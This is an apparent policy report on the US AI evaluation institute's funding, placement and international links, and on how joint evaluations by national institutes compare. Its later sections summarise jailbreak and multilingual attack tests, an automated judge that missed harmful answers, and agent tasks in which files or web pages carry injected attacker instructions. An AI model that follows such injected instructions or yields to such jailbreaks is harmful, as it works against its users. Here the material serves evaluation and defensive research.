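Published comparisons put UK AISI's funding at almost six times, about eight times or ten times that of the US institute. The estimates differ mostly because they count different years and different American funds. DSIT allocated £66 million to UK AISI for 2025/26 and planned £60 million for each of the next four years. The American figure is $10 million, or $15 million including half of the technology loan.

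To compare them, one needs an exchange rate. Hürriyet Daily News' *UK pledges more funding to guard against AI risks* converted £120 million to $161 million in October 2026, so a pound was worth about $1.34. In millions of dollars, the main combinations are

$$\frac{66\times1.34}{15}\approx5.9\qquad\frac{60\times1.34}{10}\approx8.0\qquad\frac{66\times1.34}{10}\approx8.8$$

Transformer's "almost six times" fits the larger British budget divided by the American total, including the loan. ABC News's one-eighth fits the American appropriation alone divided by the smaller British budget. The Software & Information Industry Association's "10x" was probably 8.8 rounded up, since a tenfold gap would require a British budget of about £75 million. None of the three is badly wrong, but six is the fairest ratio for comparing what the two institutes had to spend in the year Transformer described.

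The gap may soon widen. HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain's ambitious plan for AI* (2026) announced an additional £120 million for UK AISI but gave no timeframe. If the government spread the money evenly over the three years to 2029/30, UK AISI's annual budget would reach £100 million, or $134 million, more than 13 times the American appropriation. If Congress provided the full $20 million in H.R. 9363, the ratio would fall to just under seven.

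The staff estimates are harder to reconcile, since one puts UK AISI at more than three times the size of the US institute and the other at ten times. A tenfold gap is hard to believe, because it would leave the US institute with perhaps one or two dozen people to carry out more than 40 evaluations. If Transformer is right about both money and staff, UK AISI has roughly twice as much to spend per person, which can pay for computing, outside research and better salaries.

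The British also plan funding further ahead. DSIT's figures cover the next four years, although a later government could change them, while the American institute depends on an annual spending bill. A specialist would consider this difference when deciding whether to leave a well-paid company job.

### Are the reasons for NIST good ones?

The argument for NIST is that developers share more information with a body that can't regulate them, NIST already has the measurement expertise, a technical agency is shielded from politics, and standards bodies abroad already know NIST as a partner. Each point has some merit, but only some favor NIST over another host.

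British experience suggests that a lack of enforcement powers is not enough by itself to make developers cooperate. UK AISI had no power to punish anyone in 2024, yet Rowe's *MPs on AI* reported that some developers still hadn't let it test their models before release, despite an agreement at a summit the previous November. In May 2026, according to Westminster Brief, a minister told Parliament that the institute had worked with all the frontier companies before they released models, including with Anthropic on Mythos. By then it had more staff and a stronger reputation, but no new legal powers. Companies seem to cooperate when testers tell them something useful.

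NIST doesn't regulate AI companies, which probably still helps the institute get the most sensitive material, such as models without safeguards. An Energy Department laboratory would have the same advantage. NIST also isn't fully separate from regulation, because the commerce secretary oversees both NIST and export controls. The White House would be a worse home for the institute, since officials there took part in deciding whether Anthropic could sell its models.

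NIST's measurement expertise shows in the institute's guidance on statistics, and the CAISI+ memo cites NIST's encryption standards as an example for safety benchmarks. But testing also requires people who can get a model to show a dangerous ability, and UK AISI hired such people without being part of a measurement agency. If the US institute left NIST, its guidance would probably suffer more than its tests, at least at first.

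Being in NIST largely failed to shield the institute from politics in 2026. The White House reportedly had one director removed and halted public assessments. Guidance fared better, as NIST's November draft on uplift showed. NIST's procedures seem to protect work that doesn't name companies or embarrass powerful people.

A separate agency might not be much safer. Garcia and Siegel Singh point to the Supreme Court's decision in *Slaughter*, a case about the president's power to dismiss a member of the Federal Trade Commission. They expect such rulings to erode neutral technical oversight by federal agencies, which is partly why they turn to private auditors. Their clearinghouse would still need government oversight, so a president could try to influence who gets accredited, but silencing a dozen auditing firms would be harder than silencing one office.

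NIST's standing abroad is a better argument for keeping the institute there. The Software & Information Industry Association calls NIST's international influence "unmatched", and scientists in other countries have worked with NIST for decades on subjects other than AI. Japan's institute is in a technology agency and Singapore's is in a university. Both can deal with a civilian laboratory like NIST more easily than with the US military or the president's staff.

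That trust depends on how NIST behaves. In 2013, reports based on leaked documents suggested that the NSA had planted a weakness in a random number generator that NIST had recommended for encryption. NIST withdrew the generator the following year, and outside reviewers told it to rely less on the NSA's expertise. The institute now works with the NSA too. In 2025, the U.S. Department of Commerce told the institute to help "ensure US dominance of international AI standards", which may put off foreign partners. The government would be wiser to avoid such language if it wants other countries to accept its tests as neutral.

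### Would another host solve the problems?

Critics say that the institute has little influence, too little money, and limited access to classified work, and that its host promotes the industry. These complaints are mostly fair, but they justify moving the institute only if a move would fix the problems.

The institute played a small part in the Mythos decisions, plausibly because it was far removed from the people in power. Making the institute an independent office in Commerce would remove one layer of management between it and the secretary. That might not change much, because the institute's technical evidence seems to have had little effect even on the officials who heard it.

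UK AISI shared one of its leaders with the prime minister to get his attention, but it stayed in a government department and kept publishing. American officials could copy that by appointing someone from the institute as a part-time adviser to the president. Moving the whole institute to the White House would be a more direct way to bring it closer to the president, but the rest of the staff would need to keep their distance from people hoping for a particular result.

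A White House office would also be a poor place to run a laboratory. Such an office has no test facilities and normally works through other agencies, so NIST or another laboratory would still have to hold the research agreements. Its senior staff tend to leave with the president. The institute survived the change of administration in 2025 partly because it was part of an agency whose work continued.

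Money is a stronger reason to leave, but only if the new host would provide it. Transformer reports that a House rule prevented lawmakers from authorizing more than the $20 million ceiling appropriators had set for the institute. Changing hosts wouldn't remove such a ceiling unless appropriators agreed. The Energy Department's science office alone spends more than $8 billion a year, so it could find $80 million, about what UK AISI gets, more easily than NIST could. But in a bad budget year, the office might need that money for other projects, such as a particle accelerator.

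The conflict with Commerce's duty to promote industry is serious. Transformer quotes the department's mission as creating "the conditions for economic growth and opportunity for all communities", and the institute's own tasks include resisting foreign regulation of American products. A report that a leading American model is unsafe could reduce its sales abroad. The commerce secretary would have a reason to delay that report even if nobody at NIST had one.

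No proposed host is free of such conflicts. The Energy Department has a supercomputing agreement with AI companies. Transformer counts this as an advantage, but it also makes the department their partner. The War Department buys AI and has its own view of how soldiers should use it. The State Department promotes American interests abroad. In Britain, DSIT runs a fund worth up to £500 million to build up British AI while its institute looks for flaws in AI models. The British arrangement seems to work because the institute can publish awkward findings. A clear right to publish would therefore help the US institute more than a change of department.

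The strongest argument for moving the institute to the Energy Department is classified work. The department's weapons laboratories have cleared staff, secure computers and knowledge of nuclear weapons that no university or company can match. The CAISI+ memo proposes giving the institute its own high-security computing, which accounts for part of the proposal's high setup cost. NIST has testing partners with security clearances through the TRAINS task force, but the institute may have to wait to use their secure rooms and experts. The president's June order gave the classified work on hacking to other agencies.

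Partnerships can solve much of this without a move. UK AISI works with the National Cyber Security Centre and, according to Parallel Parliament, with the Defence Science and Technology Laboratory. The US institute could make a standing agreement with an Energy Department laboratory for computing time and a few specialists with security clearances. If it moved there entirely, more of its results could become secret, and foreign institutes would have to get permission for conversations they can now have just by making a video call.

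Moving the institute would be disruptive under any of these plans. Developers would want their lawyers to review new agreements, and foreign institutes would have to establish who was now responsible for what. The institute is so small that its work would suffer if even five specialists chose this time to leave. A new host would have to offer a large and certain benefit to justify the disruption. So far only the Energy Department's secure facilities come close, and the institute could use those without moving.

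### What if testing became compulsory?

Mandatory testing before release would weaken the main argument for housing the institute in an agency without regulatory powers, because developers could no longer refuse to take part. Goodwill would still matter, because testers learn a great deal from engineers who explain which settings make a model perform best. A reluctant company could submit its model as the law required and leave the testers to work out those settings themselves.

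Someone would also have to decide what happens after a bad result. The Hawley–Blumenthal bill would bar developers from releasing a covered model unless they complied with the Energy Department's program, and would fine violators at least $1 million a day. If NIST had such powers, companies might become more careful about what they told its other laboratories, including those that don't work on AI.

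A past House bill would have given NIST a policing role by making it audit whether federal agencies followed its cybersecurity framework. New America's *Can NIST be the Savior of Federal Cybersecurity?* supported the audits but argued that another agency should do them. An agency that writes voluntary advice with industry's help will get less help once it starts punishing people for ignoring that advice, and this reasoning applies to the AI institute too.

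ControlAI, a British campaign group, proposes turning UK AISI, which tests AI models, into an independent regulator that could also enforce safety standards. Testers who found a danger would then not have to persuade someone else to act. The European Commission can already do both, since its AI Office can evaluate models and the Commission can fine their developers. But those enforcement powers only began to apply in August 2026, so it is too early to know whether companies have become less open with the AI Office's scientists.

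The United States could divide the work instead. The institute would stay in NIST and test models, while a separate office, perhaps the one in the FRONTIER Act, would decide whether a developer had met the legal requirements. The law would need to specify which results the institute must give that office. Companies would treat the institute as the regulator's laboratory if it had to share everything, but officials would pressure it over every choice if it could decide what to share.

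Private evaluators could do some of the work, and NIST knows how to supervise them. Since 1995 it has run a program with Canada's government to check encryption products. Private laboratories accredited by NIST test the products, and officials from the two countries review the results. Federal agencies may buy only products that have passed, so companies that want to sell to them must take part, even though NIST is not a regulator. But some companies have waited in the queue for more than a year, by which time an AI model would be out of date.

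Delays of that kind would be the main practical danger of compulsory testing. Suppose six developers each release six important models a year, and each model needs five evaluators for four weeks. That is 720 person-weeks of work, enough to occupy 16 people for a 45-week working year. An institute of about 40 could just manage this if releases were evenly spaced. But releases cluster, because companies tend to answer a rival's launch with one of their own. Four models in the same month would need 20 evaluators at once, and companies would call the White House during every week of delay to ask to go first.

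## What connects the US institute to its counterparts abroad?

The US institute has three kinds of link with its counterparts abroad: membership in the Network, agreements between pairs of governments, and work on formal international standards. None legally requires the institute to test a model, share a result or spend money. But governments can drop some links more easily than others, and the documents the links produce differ greatly in authority.

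### How the Network began

The Network grew out of a May 2024 summit in Seoul, where leaders of ten countries and the European Union endorsed the *Seoul Statement of Intent toward International Cooperation on AI Safety Science* (2024), a short text published by the UK government. They declared a "shared intent to take steps" toward a common scientific understanding of AI safety. These steps "may include" sharing information about models, monitoring harms, and exchanging tests and datasets. They described the network itself only as a "shared ambition". Governments use such wording to cooperate without taking on legal obligations.

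Gina Raimondo, then the US commerce secretary, announced the network at the summit. According to *The AI Safety Institute International Network* (2024), a report from the Washington think tank CSIS, Germany and Italy had endorsed the statement but did not become founding members, while Kenya joined without having endorsed it. A month before the first meeting, neither Kenya nor Australia had clearly said whether it would set up an institute. A government could therefore join by naming an office to take part, even if it had no laboratory able to test models.

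The Commerce and State Departments hosted that first meeting in San Francisco in November 2024. The members were, and still are, Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States. The US institute became the first chair. ANSI's *U.S. Launches International AI Safety Network with Global Partners* (2024) lists the opening topics as AI-generated content, tests of foundation models (large general-purpose models) and risk assessment. TIME reported that Raimondo told the meeting that advancing AI as fast as possible without thinking of the consequences "isn't the smart thing to do".

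In their *Mission Statement* (2024), members of the International Network of AI Safety Institutes planned to work together on research, testing, guidance and "inclusion", which meant helping countries at all levels of development take part. Each of the four plans includes the phrase "as appropriate" or "where appropriate", so a member could decline to share a test result without going against the statement.

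The launch came with more than $11 million for research on AI-generated content, but none of it went into a common fund. NIST's *U.S. Department of Commerce & U.S. Department of State Launch the International* lists separate pledges from three governments, two foundations and a fund supported by AI developers. The pledges total $11.3 million counting only the first of South Korea's four yearly payments, and nearly $17 million counting all four. The largest first-year pledge was $3.8 million from USAID, the American foreign aid agency, for work in developing countries that included this research. The next administration dismantled USAID in 2025.

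### Who decides and who does the work

The Seoul Statement set no rules for leadership or voting. CSIS concluded that, by default, members would either decide by consensus or join only the projects they chose. Neither the mission statement nor the later announcement of the Network's new name mentions a voting rule, a common budget or a separate secretariat.

In practice, the Network seems to work by consensus rather than majority vote. Members discussed a proposal to change its name when they met in Vancouver in July 2025, but dropped it after some of them objected, according to the head of South Korea's institute, whom Yoo (2025) interviewed for *AI safety institutes remain focused despite politics, South Korean official says*.

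CSIS wanted members that contributed more to have a greater say, and it urged the United States to earn leadership by committing staff and money. It also saw a commercial reason to stay close to the EU AI Office, which was about to write codes of practice for the developers of the most advanced models, almost all of them American. Microsoft paid for the report, though that doesn't make the argument wrong. The commercial argument would also appeal to an administration that wants its institute to resist foreign regulation.

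Members of the Network volunteer for its work. For the Vancouver meeting, Australia and Canada led a research agenda on AI-generated content, and Singapore and the United Kingdom published the results of the Network's third joint test, according to the Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources. The department listed nine members as present and did not mention Kenya. In 2026, Singapore, Canada and France each wrote a paper on a question that earlier talks had left open, such as what an evaluator with little money should test first.

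Much of the work therefore depends on the UK. *The UK's Contribution to Developing the International Governance of AI Safety* (2025), an article on the international law blog Opinio Juris, calls UK AISI the only well-resourced institute and notes that it leads or co-leads many of the Network's activities. The Network has no budget for a finance ministry to cut, but it also can't hire anyone to finish a project when a member's staff leave.

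### How "safety" left the name

Britain and the United States had both dropped "safety" from their institutes' names by June 2025. The Network did the same that December, when its members met in San Diego alongside NeurIPS, a large AI research conference. It became the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, and Britain took on the new role of coordinator. Yoo (2025) reported in *Global AI safety group rebranding reflects changing focus, South Korea says* that the new name followed British-led calls to drop the old one.

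The members' official reason for the new name was technical. They said in the UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward* that it was meant to help the science of measurement keep up with AI. The British minister, Kanishka Narayan, said the Network's mission was to make trust "the foundation of progress". The head of the Korean institute cited rapid changes in AI since the Network began. Hersey and Yoo (2025) report in *Global AI safety network latest to drop ‘safety’ from name* that a draft document they saw called the change a "re-focus".

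The members' 2025 mission leaves out parts of the 2024 version. In 2024 they wanted to help governments understand the risks of advanced AI and to "suggest solutions" that would minimize harm. The 2025 mission covers shared scientific understanding and internationally recognized ways to measure what advanced AI can do. It doesn't mention solutions, the plan to involve countries at all levels of development, or AI-generated content, which had attracted the launch money. Part of the inclusion goal survives as a technical point in UK AISI's *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations*, in which members agreed that evaluators should consider different languages and cultures because a safeguard that works in one language may fail in another.

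A skeptic would say that the members were following politics in London and Washington. The Opinio Juris article described a "sharp turn" in British policy on AI safety a few weeks before the San Diego meeting, and the Network's change fits the same pattern. The timing also supports the skeptics. AI was progressing just as quickly in July 2025, when some members blocked the new name, so progress alone can't explain why they accepted it five months later. Nobody has said publicly who objected or what changed their minds. They may have decided that the word mattered less than keeping the two largest institutes involved.

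If so, it was probably a good compromise. Canada, Singapore and South Korea still call their own institutes AI safety institutes, and the new mission does not stop them from studying harm. Governments that disagree about regulation can still agree on how to report a margin of error. The drawback is that a country that learns of a dangerous ability through the Network has to look elsewhere for advice on how to respond.

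The narrower program has produced its first guidance on good evaluation practice, written for private evaluators as well as governments. Members marked its completion at a meeting in Seoul in July 2026, according to UK AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026). Next they plan to agree on further practices, especially for testing agents.

### Agreements between two governments

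The US institute's oldest agreement with a foreign partner is a memorandum of understanding that the American and British governments signed on April 1, 2024. According to the British summary, *Collaboration on the safety of AI* (UK government, 2024), the two institutes intended to develop a shared approach to evaluations and carry out at least one joint test on a publicly accessible model. They would also collaborate on research, "explore" staff exchanges, and share information across all their work as far as laws and contracts allowed. The condition about contracts matters a great deal because an institute's contracts with developers cover much of what it knows about unreleased models.

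The more prominent US-UK Technology Prosperity Deal followed in September 2025, during President Trump's state visit to Britain. It covers AI, nuclear energy and quantum computing. Its only clause on the institutes, in the White House's *Memorandum of Understanding Between the Government of the United States of America*, calls for CAISI and UK AISI to work toward best practices in measurement and standards, improve understanding of the most advanced models, and exchange staff. The White House's *President Trump Signs Technology Prosperity Deal with United Kingdom* (2025) described this as strengthening and refocusing the institutes' partnership.

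The deal creates no legal obligations and commits neither side to spend anything. Either government can end it by written notice, and if they can't agree on a date, the deal ends after 180 days. It also takes effect only "alongside substantive progress" on a separate trade deal, so the clause on AI measurement depends on talks about food and taxes.

Those talks went badly, and in December 2025, about two weeks after the San Diego meeting, officials confirmed that the United States had suspended its technology deal with the UK. According to the Washington Examiner's *US pauses ‘historic’ technology agreement with UK over trade concerns* (2025), the British attributed the suspension to American demands for concessions in areas unrelated to technology. Michael Kratsios, whom Lutnick reportedly asked a few months later to help manage the institute, tied the deal's revival to progress on trade,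 according to TRT World's *UK seeks swift talks after US pauses tech cooperation deal*.

Talks restarted in February 2026, but the deal had only partly resumed by late October. *The UK-US Tech Deal Exposes the Limits of Britain's AI Ambitions* (Kirkwood, 2026) explains that the two governments still disagreed about Britain's online safety rules and its 2% tax on the revenues of large search engines, social media services and online marketplaces. Washington had threatened 100% tariffs on countries that introduce such taxes.

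The institutes kept working together after the 2025 deal was suspended, and they published their joint test of Kimi K3 in July 2026, while the deal was still in doubt. The 2024 memorandum and NIST's general powers probably provide enough basis for that work. Neither government has announced an end to the memorandum, and the 2025 deal expressly leaves existing agreements unchanged. The suspension mainly deprived the institutes of political support for work they could already do, although it is a poor time to ask for money to send staff abroad while the deal is paused.

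Neither memorandum covers what a government tells private companies. In October 2026, The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models* (2026) cited a Telegraph report that the Trump administration had asked American developers not to give UK AISI new models before release, then dropped the request. Such a request would not have broken any promise in either document.

In October 2025, Washington signed similar technology deals with Japan and South Korea that also provide for cooperation with those countries' institutes. The US institute opened a dialogue with the EU AI Office on evaluation tools in 2024. There is much less public evidence of joint work under these arrangements than with the British.

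Some newer links do not involve the US institute. The American and British defense ministries set up an AI partnership in September 2026 to work on autonomous systems and protecting infrastructure, according to Business Quarter's *UK-US AI partnership targets critical infrastructure* (2026). Khan (2026) reported in *Canada, South Korea sign AI safety and innovation agreement* that the Canadian and Korean institutes signed a memorandum in July.

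Britain and Canada renewed their partnership in October. The Cabinet Office's *UK-Canada renewed AI security partnership* (2026) promises regular exchanges on the abilities and risks of advanced models, and the two governments will explore coordinated evaluations and staff exchanges. They will pass sensitive reports through the Five Eyes, their intelligence alliance with the United States, Australia and New Zealand. American intelligence agencies may therefore see some of these reports even if the scientists at CAISSI don't.

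### From a national guideline to an international standard

The Network's guidance is optional advice from its ten members. A formal international standard takes much longer to write but has more authority. Most of this work on AI takes place in SC 42, a joint committee that the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) created in 2017. Its best-known standard is ISO/IEC 42001, published in 2023, which covers how an organization should manage its use and development of AI.

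NIST has no vote on the joint ISO and IEC committee on AI standards. ISO and IEC admit one national body per country, and the American one is ANSI, a private nonprofit that also runs the committee's secretariat. NIST's scientists join experts from companies, universities and other agencies on a US committee, which agrees on a national position for ANSI to submit. To influence a standard, NIST therefore has to persuade American companies first and then foreign delegations.

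NIST could try to make its advice on benchmark tests, NIST AI 800-2, an international standard by rewriting it as one of its "zero drafts" and offering it to the US committee, which could propose a new project to SC 42. Two-thirds of the participating countries that vote would have to approve the project, and at least five would have to assign experts to it. The Network could help because its members come from nine countries and the EU, but each institute would need to persuade its own national standards body.

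A working group would then redraft the text, often heavily, and countries would comment over several rounds. At the main vote, at least two-thirds of the participating members that vote must approve the draft, and no more than a quarter of all votes may be negative. For example, if 24 participating members and 16 other countries voted, the draft would need approval from at least 16 of the 24, and it would fail if more than 10 of the 40 opposed it. The process usually takes about three years. A standard on how to report uncertainty would probably still be useful by then, but one that specified particular test questions would be useless.

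NIST has already aligned its requirements for encryption products with an international standard. Its 2001 requirements, FIPS 140-2, became the basis of an ISO and IEC standard in 2006. The international committee revised that standard in 2012, and in 2019 NIST replaced its own requirements with a document that mostly refers readers to the international text. American companies could then build to rules that foreign buyers also recognized, but NIST gave up sole control of the wording.

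Trade law is the main reason to develop standards through SC 42, even though that route is slow. World Trade Organization (WTO) rules require governments to base their technical regulations on relevant international standards unless those standards would be ineffective or inappropriate. The Network's guidance doesn't qualify as an international standard, because it doesn't come from a body open to all WTO members. A country that made AI testing compulsory could therefore ignore the Network's guidance, but it would have to explain any departure from an ISO standard. This makes SC 42 more useful than Network meetings to an American administration worried about foreign regulation.

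Unlike the Network, SC 42 includes China. China could support a text on statistics, but it would not support a test for Communist Party narratives like the one in the DeepSeek report.

Allies can object too. In 2018, national delegations kept two NSA-designed ciphers out of an encryption standard after experts from countries including Germany, Japan and Israel questioned the agency's motives. CAISSI may face the same suspicion if it takes its joint guidance with the NSA to an international committee.

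The Network and the memorandums support the development of formal standards but do not create any. The Seoul Statement promised to promote their development and adoption, the 2024 memorandum anticipated international standards for safety testing, and Britain and Canada now plan to identify priorities for common security standards. When scientists have already agreed on terms and methods, a standards committee can finish its debates months sooner, but someone still has to submit the proposal and attend meetings for three years.

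### What the US institute has contributed under its new names

The US institute handed over leadership of the Network in 2025 but continued to take part. As CAISI, it hosted the San Diego meeting that December and helped write the list of agreed practices that members published in February 2026. NIST's *International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation, and Science Publishes Consensus Areas* (2026) states that the list reflected many of CAISI's efforts, including the draft of 800-2. UK AISI supported this claim when it named 800-2 as the most notable of the existing publications that the Network's July guidance builds on.

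This is a substantial contribution for an institute of its size, but a narrow one, because the US institute led none of the work that Australia listed in Vancouver and wrote none of the three papers that accompanied the Seoul meeting. Its influence on the Network in 2026 came mainly from a document it had written for American readers.

NIST also gave a political reason for taking part. CAISI wanted to promote practices that "reflect American values, and counter authoritarian influence", and it would "continue to advocate for U.S. interests". This language may put off foreign scientists, but it gives the institute's staff an answer when someone in Washington asks why they are flying to Seoul. NIST also credited CAISI with founding the Network, although the institute had a different name and worked for a different president at the time. NIST would have little reason to claim that credit if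 it planned to leave the Network.

Less is known about the period since the institute became CAISSI. UK AISI still listed the United States as a member in July, and no withdrawal is known. In November, NIST released a draft on measuring uplift, which is the clearest sign of work that other institutes could use, though nothing suggests that CAISSI wrote it with the Network. The Network's plan to work on agents would suit CAISSI well because CAISSI has done research on hijacking.

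UK AISI has described itself as coordinator only for 2026, so the members may soon have to extend its term or choose another coordinator. The US looks unlikely to return to the leadership while its institute has no permanent director to send.

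## When do two institutes' results agree, and what have joint tests shown?

National measurement laboratories check one another through interlaboratory comparisons. Several laboratories measure the same object, such as a steel weight sent from country to country, and each reports a value with a stated uncertainty. Their results agree if the values differ by no more than the uncertainties allow. AI institutes can do much the same with a downloadable model, which is easier to send abroad than a weight. Their joint tests since 2024 have shown that the hard part is making sure everyone measures the same thing.

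### A score for agreement

Metrologists compare two results with the score

$$E=\frac{x_1-x_2}{\sqrt{U_1^2+U_2^2}}$$

where $x_1$ and $x_2$ are the results and $U_1$ and $U_2$ are their expanded uncertainties. An expanded uncertainty is about two standard errors, which should cover the true value roughly 95% of the time if the laboratory has allowed for every source of error. Two results agree if $E$ lies between −1 and 1.

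Suppose two institutes test the same model on computer security. Each draws its own 200 questions at random from one large pool. The model scores 62% at the first institute and 70% at the second. The expanded uncertainties are

$$U_1=2\sqrt{\frac{0.62\times0.38}{200}}\approx0.069\qquad U_2=2\sqrt{\frac{0.70\times0.30}{200}}\approx0.065$$

and so

$$E=\frac{0.62-0.70}{\sqrt{0.069^2+0.065^2}}\approx-0.85$$

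Chance alone could therefore explain the whole eight-point gap. If each institute had used about 280 questions, the same gap would have reached the limit.

Two results can agree in this sense without being precise. If each institute used only 20 questions, their scores could differ by almost 30 points and still agree. A laboratory can always pass by stating a large uncertainty, so metrologists look at the size of $U$ as well as $E$.

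The formula also assumes that the institutes drew their questions separately. But they often run the same public benchmark, so an unusually hard set of questions lowers both scores. The formula then overstates how much the scores could differ by chance, and the institutes should compare their results question by question instead.

Suppose both institutes had used the same 200 questions. The model answered 120 correctly at both and 56 wrongly at both. It got another 4 right only at the first institute and 20 right only at the second. The scores are still 62% and 70%, but only the 24 questions with different outcomes bear on the gap. With two standard errors as the margin, this paired analysis gives a difference of

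$$0.08\pm2\times\frac{\sqrt{24-16^2/200}}{200}\approx0.08\pm0.048$$

Zero is well outside that range, so random variation in the model's answers is a poor explanation for the difference. The same two scores that agreed in the first case therefore disagree in this one. The institutes would have to exchange results for each question to discover this, because the averages alone don't show it.

Neither calculation accounts for differences in method. One institute may word its prompts differently, give the model different tools, grade more strictly or test in another language. Any of these can move a whole set of scores in one direction, and adding more test questions won't shrink the effect.

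Physical laboratories estimate such effects and include them in $U$. If reasonable changes to the prompt moved each score in the example by five points either way, the uncertainties would grow to about 0.085 and 0.082, and $E$ would shrink to −0.68. Including these effects is honest, but if an institute adds enough such allowances, its results will agree with everyone else's, so finding out why the results differ is usually more useful.

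### The 2024 pilot

The International Network of AI Safety Institutes (2024) ran a joint test just before its first meeting. In October and November 2024, the American, British and Singaporean institutes each tested Llama 3.1 405B, a downloadable model from Meta. Their specialists met weekly and recorded the settings they chose. They also used two software platforms, Britain's Inspect and Singapore's Moonshot, to see how well the platforms worked together.

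All three institutes ran GSM8K, a set of grade-school math problems, and SQuAD 2.0, a reading test in which some questions have no answer in the text. SQuAD results are F1 scores, which are lower when the model leaves out part of the correct answer or adds words that aren't in it.

| Institute | GSM8K, % correct | SQuAD 2.0, F1 in % | Approach to SQuAD 2.0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| US | 96.4 ± 0.5 | 82.7 ± 0.3 | No worked examples, step-by-step reasoning, detailed instructions |
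| UK | 94.8 ± 0.6 | 73.3 ± 0.4 | No worked examples, no such reasoning, basic instructions |
| Singapore | 96.2 (at first 89.9) | 77.5 | Four worked examples, no such reasoning, basic instructions |

For the math test, every institute showed the model eight worked examples and asked it to reason step by step, and the Americans and Singaporeans used the same eight. But Singapore's first score was 6.5 points below the American one. The teams exchanged code, read the transcripts together, and traced the differences to limits on the length of the model's reasoning and to the software that picked out its final answer. After the fixes, Singapore's score rose to 96.2%.

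The published results don't define the ± figures, but their size fits one standard error on GSM8K's 1,319 test questions. Singapore gave no uncertainty. Assuming the usual sampling error for its first score, the original gap between the Singaporean and American scores gives an $E$ of about 3.3, far too large for chance. The remaining gap of 1.6 points between the British and American scores gives an $E$ of almost exactly 1. Because the institutes used the same questions, a paired analysis would be the better check, and it might well show that a small difference in method remained after the debugging.

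In a physical comparison, laboratories normally submit their results before they see anyone else's, but here the teams looked for errors after they knew the other scores. If a team checks its code only when its score looks odd, its score will tend to move toward the others, even if the others share a mistake. As a partial remedy, the pilot's participants suggested registering the plan of an experiment before running it.

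The American team had spent extra time refining its instructions, and its reading score was 9.4 points higher than the British one, an $E$ of about 9. Neither score needed fixing, because the two institutes had measured the model with different amounts of help. The American score is closer to what a persistent user could get from the model, and the British score to what a casual user would see. The participants found it more informative to report the range of scores across several approaches.

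Only the US institute ran a third benchmark, MMMLU, in 14 languages. The model did best in English and much worse in languages such as Yoruba and Swahili. But the worked examples were all in English, so part of that gap may come from the test.

As measurements of a model, these results are only of historical interest. Llama 3.1 is long out of date, and the institutes knew in 2024 that the math and reading tests were probably too easy to separate good models. Easy tests were still suitable for comparing the institutes' results, because a disagreement about grade-school math was more likely to come from the laboratories than from the math itself.

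### Ten languages and an unreliable judge

The Network's next exercise, in February 2025, had one strand on languages and another on hacking. The languages strand used two downloadable models, Mistral Large and Gemma 2 27B, which are also old by now. *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (Vij, Chua and colleagues, 2026), the full account of this strand, lists participants from eight countries and the European Union, but none from the United States.

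The English test had 699 prompts about privacy, intellectual property, violent crime, nonviolent crime and jailbreaking. The institutes translated some or all of them into Cantonese, Farsi, French, Japanese, Kiswahili, Korean, Malay, Mandarin and Telugu, producing more than 6,000 new translations. Singapore gave the prompts to both models, and another language model classified each answer as acceptable, meaning safe and relevant, or unacceptable. People who knew the languages then checked the classifications.

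Human evaluators judged an average of 85.1% of one model's answers and 73.7% of the other's acceptable. The models did slightly worse in most other languages than in English, and their defenses against jailbreaking were the weakest. On privacy, however, the acceptable share was unexpectedly lower in English than in each model's best other language, by about 8 percentage points for one model and 14 for the other.

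The figures on the judge matter more for comparisons between institutes. Its ratings differed from people's on more than 5% of answers in six of the ten languages, and on 18.9% in Japanese. The Japanese team published a count for 400 answers from one of the models. People found 81 of them unacceptable. The judge flagged only 41 of those, and it flagged none of the answers that people had found acceptable.

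If one institute had relied on the judge and another on the human reviewers, they would have reported that about 90% and 80% of the answers, respectively, were acceptable. With those figures, the formula gives an $E$ of about 2, a clear disagreement, even though both institutes would have graded the same 400 answers.

The judge's most common mistake was to accept an answer that began with a warning and then helped anyway. It also missed an obvious leak in a French test, where it marked the password "Delta012" as protected even though the model had replied that the password was not "Delta012".

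Human reviewers were a better but imperfect standard. Four Korean reviewers often disagreed, and some changed their minds when they saw an answer again. Reviewers could also see the judge's verdicts while they worked, which may have influenced them. Most languages had few reviewers, and the Telugu results depended on one person.

Translation changed the meaning of some prompts. An English prompt about forging handwriting became a request to copy it in Malay, which sounds more innocent. Other prompts depended on national law. One was meant to tempt the models into violating the copyright on a work by T.S. Eliot, but the Canadian team pointed out that Eliot's copyright had expired in Canada in 2016. The same answer could therefore be unacceptable in one country and harmless in another, without any error by either institute.

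Australia and Japan also ran the Mandarin and Japanese prompts themselves, with the same settings but slightly different computing environments. This came closest to an interlaboratory comparison, but the main findings don't include a comparison of the new runs with Singapore's.

Japan's section reports that 63.7% of attacks in Japanese worked on one model, against 26.3% in English. In the main findings, around half of the responses to attacks in Japanese were acceptable for at least one model, which implies that about half the attacks worked. If the two figures for Japanese describe the same model, the difference could come from the computers or from the graders, since Japan seems to have used automated grading here and the main findings used human verdicts.

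UK AISI ran all the tests in the hacking strand. The International Network of AI Safety Institutes' *Improving Methodologies for AI Model Evaluations Across Global Languages* (2025) lists 800 attempts at Cybench, a set of 40 professional-level hacking puzzles, and 130,000 attempts at a benchmark that France had developed for its own use. Japan and South Korea translated material, and the United States and Singapore helped with the analysis.

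Agreeing on prompts beforehand saved the participants much of the debugging that the pilot had required. But one institute ran all the tests, so the exercise did not show whether a second institute would have got the same result.

### Agents are harder to compare

The third exercise, published in 2025, was the Network's largest. *International Joint Testing Exercise* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) describes two strands on agents. Singapore led the one on fraud and leaks of sensitive information, and Britain led the one on hacking. The participants were again the members other than the United States, though the hacking strand used the US institute's version of Cybench.

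Singapore's strand gave two agents 156 tasks in each of nine languages. In some tasks, the user asked for something harmful, such as a fake passport. In others, the user's request was innocent, but a file or web page contained an attacker's instructions. In the rest, an innocent request carried a hidden risk, such as a request to email someone whose name matched several contacts. The agents used simulated tools, so their actions could not affect real people.

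The larger agent passed about 46% of the tasks on average, with rates ranging from 33% to 57% across languages. The smaller agent passed about 23%, with a range of 14% to 35%. These rates are much lower than the shares judged acceptable in the earlier test of conversations, but the exercises used different models and questions.

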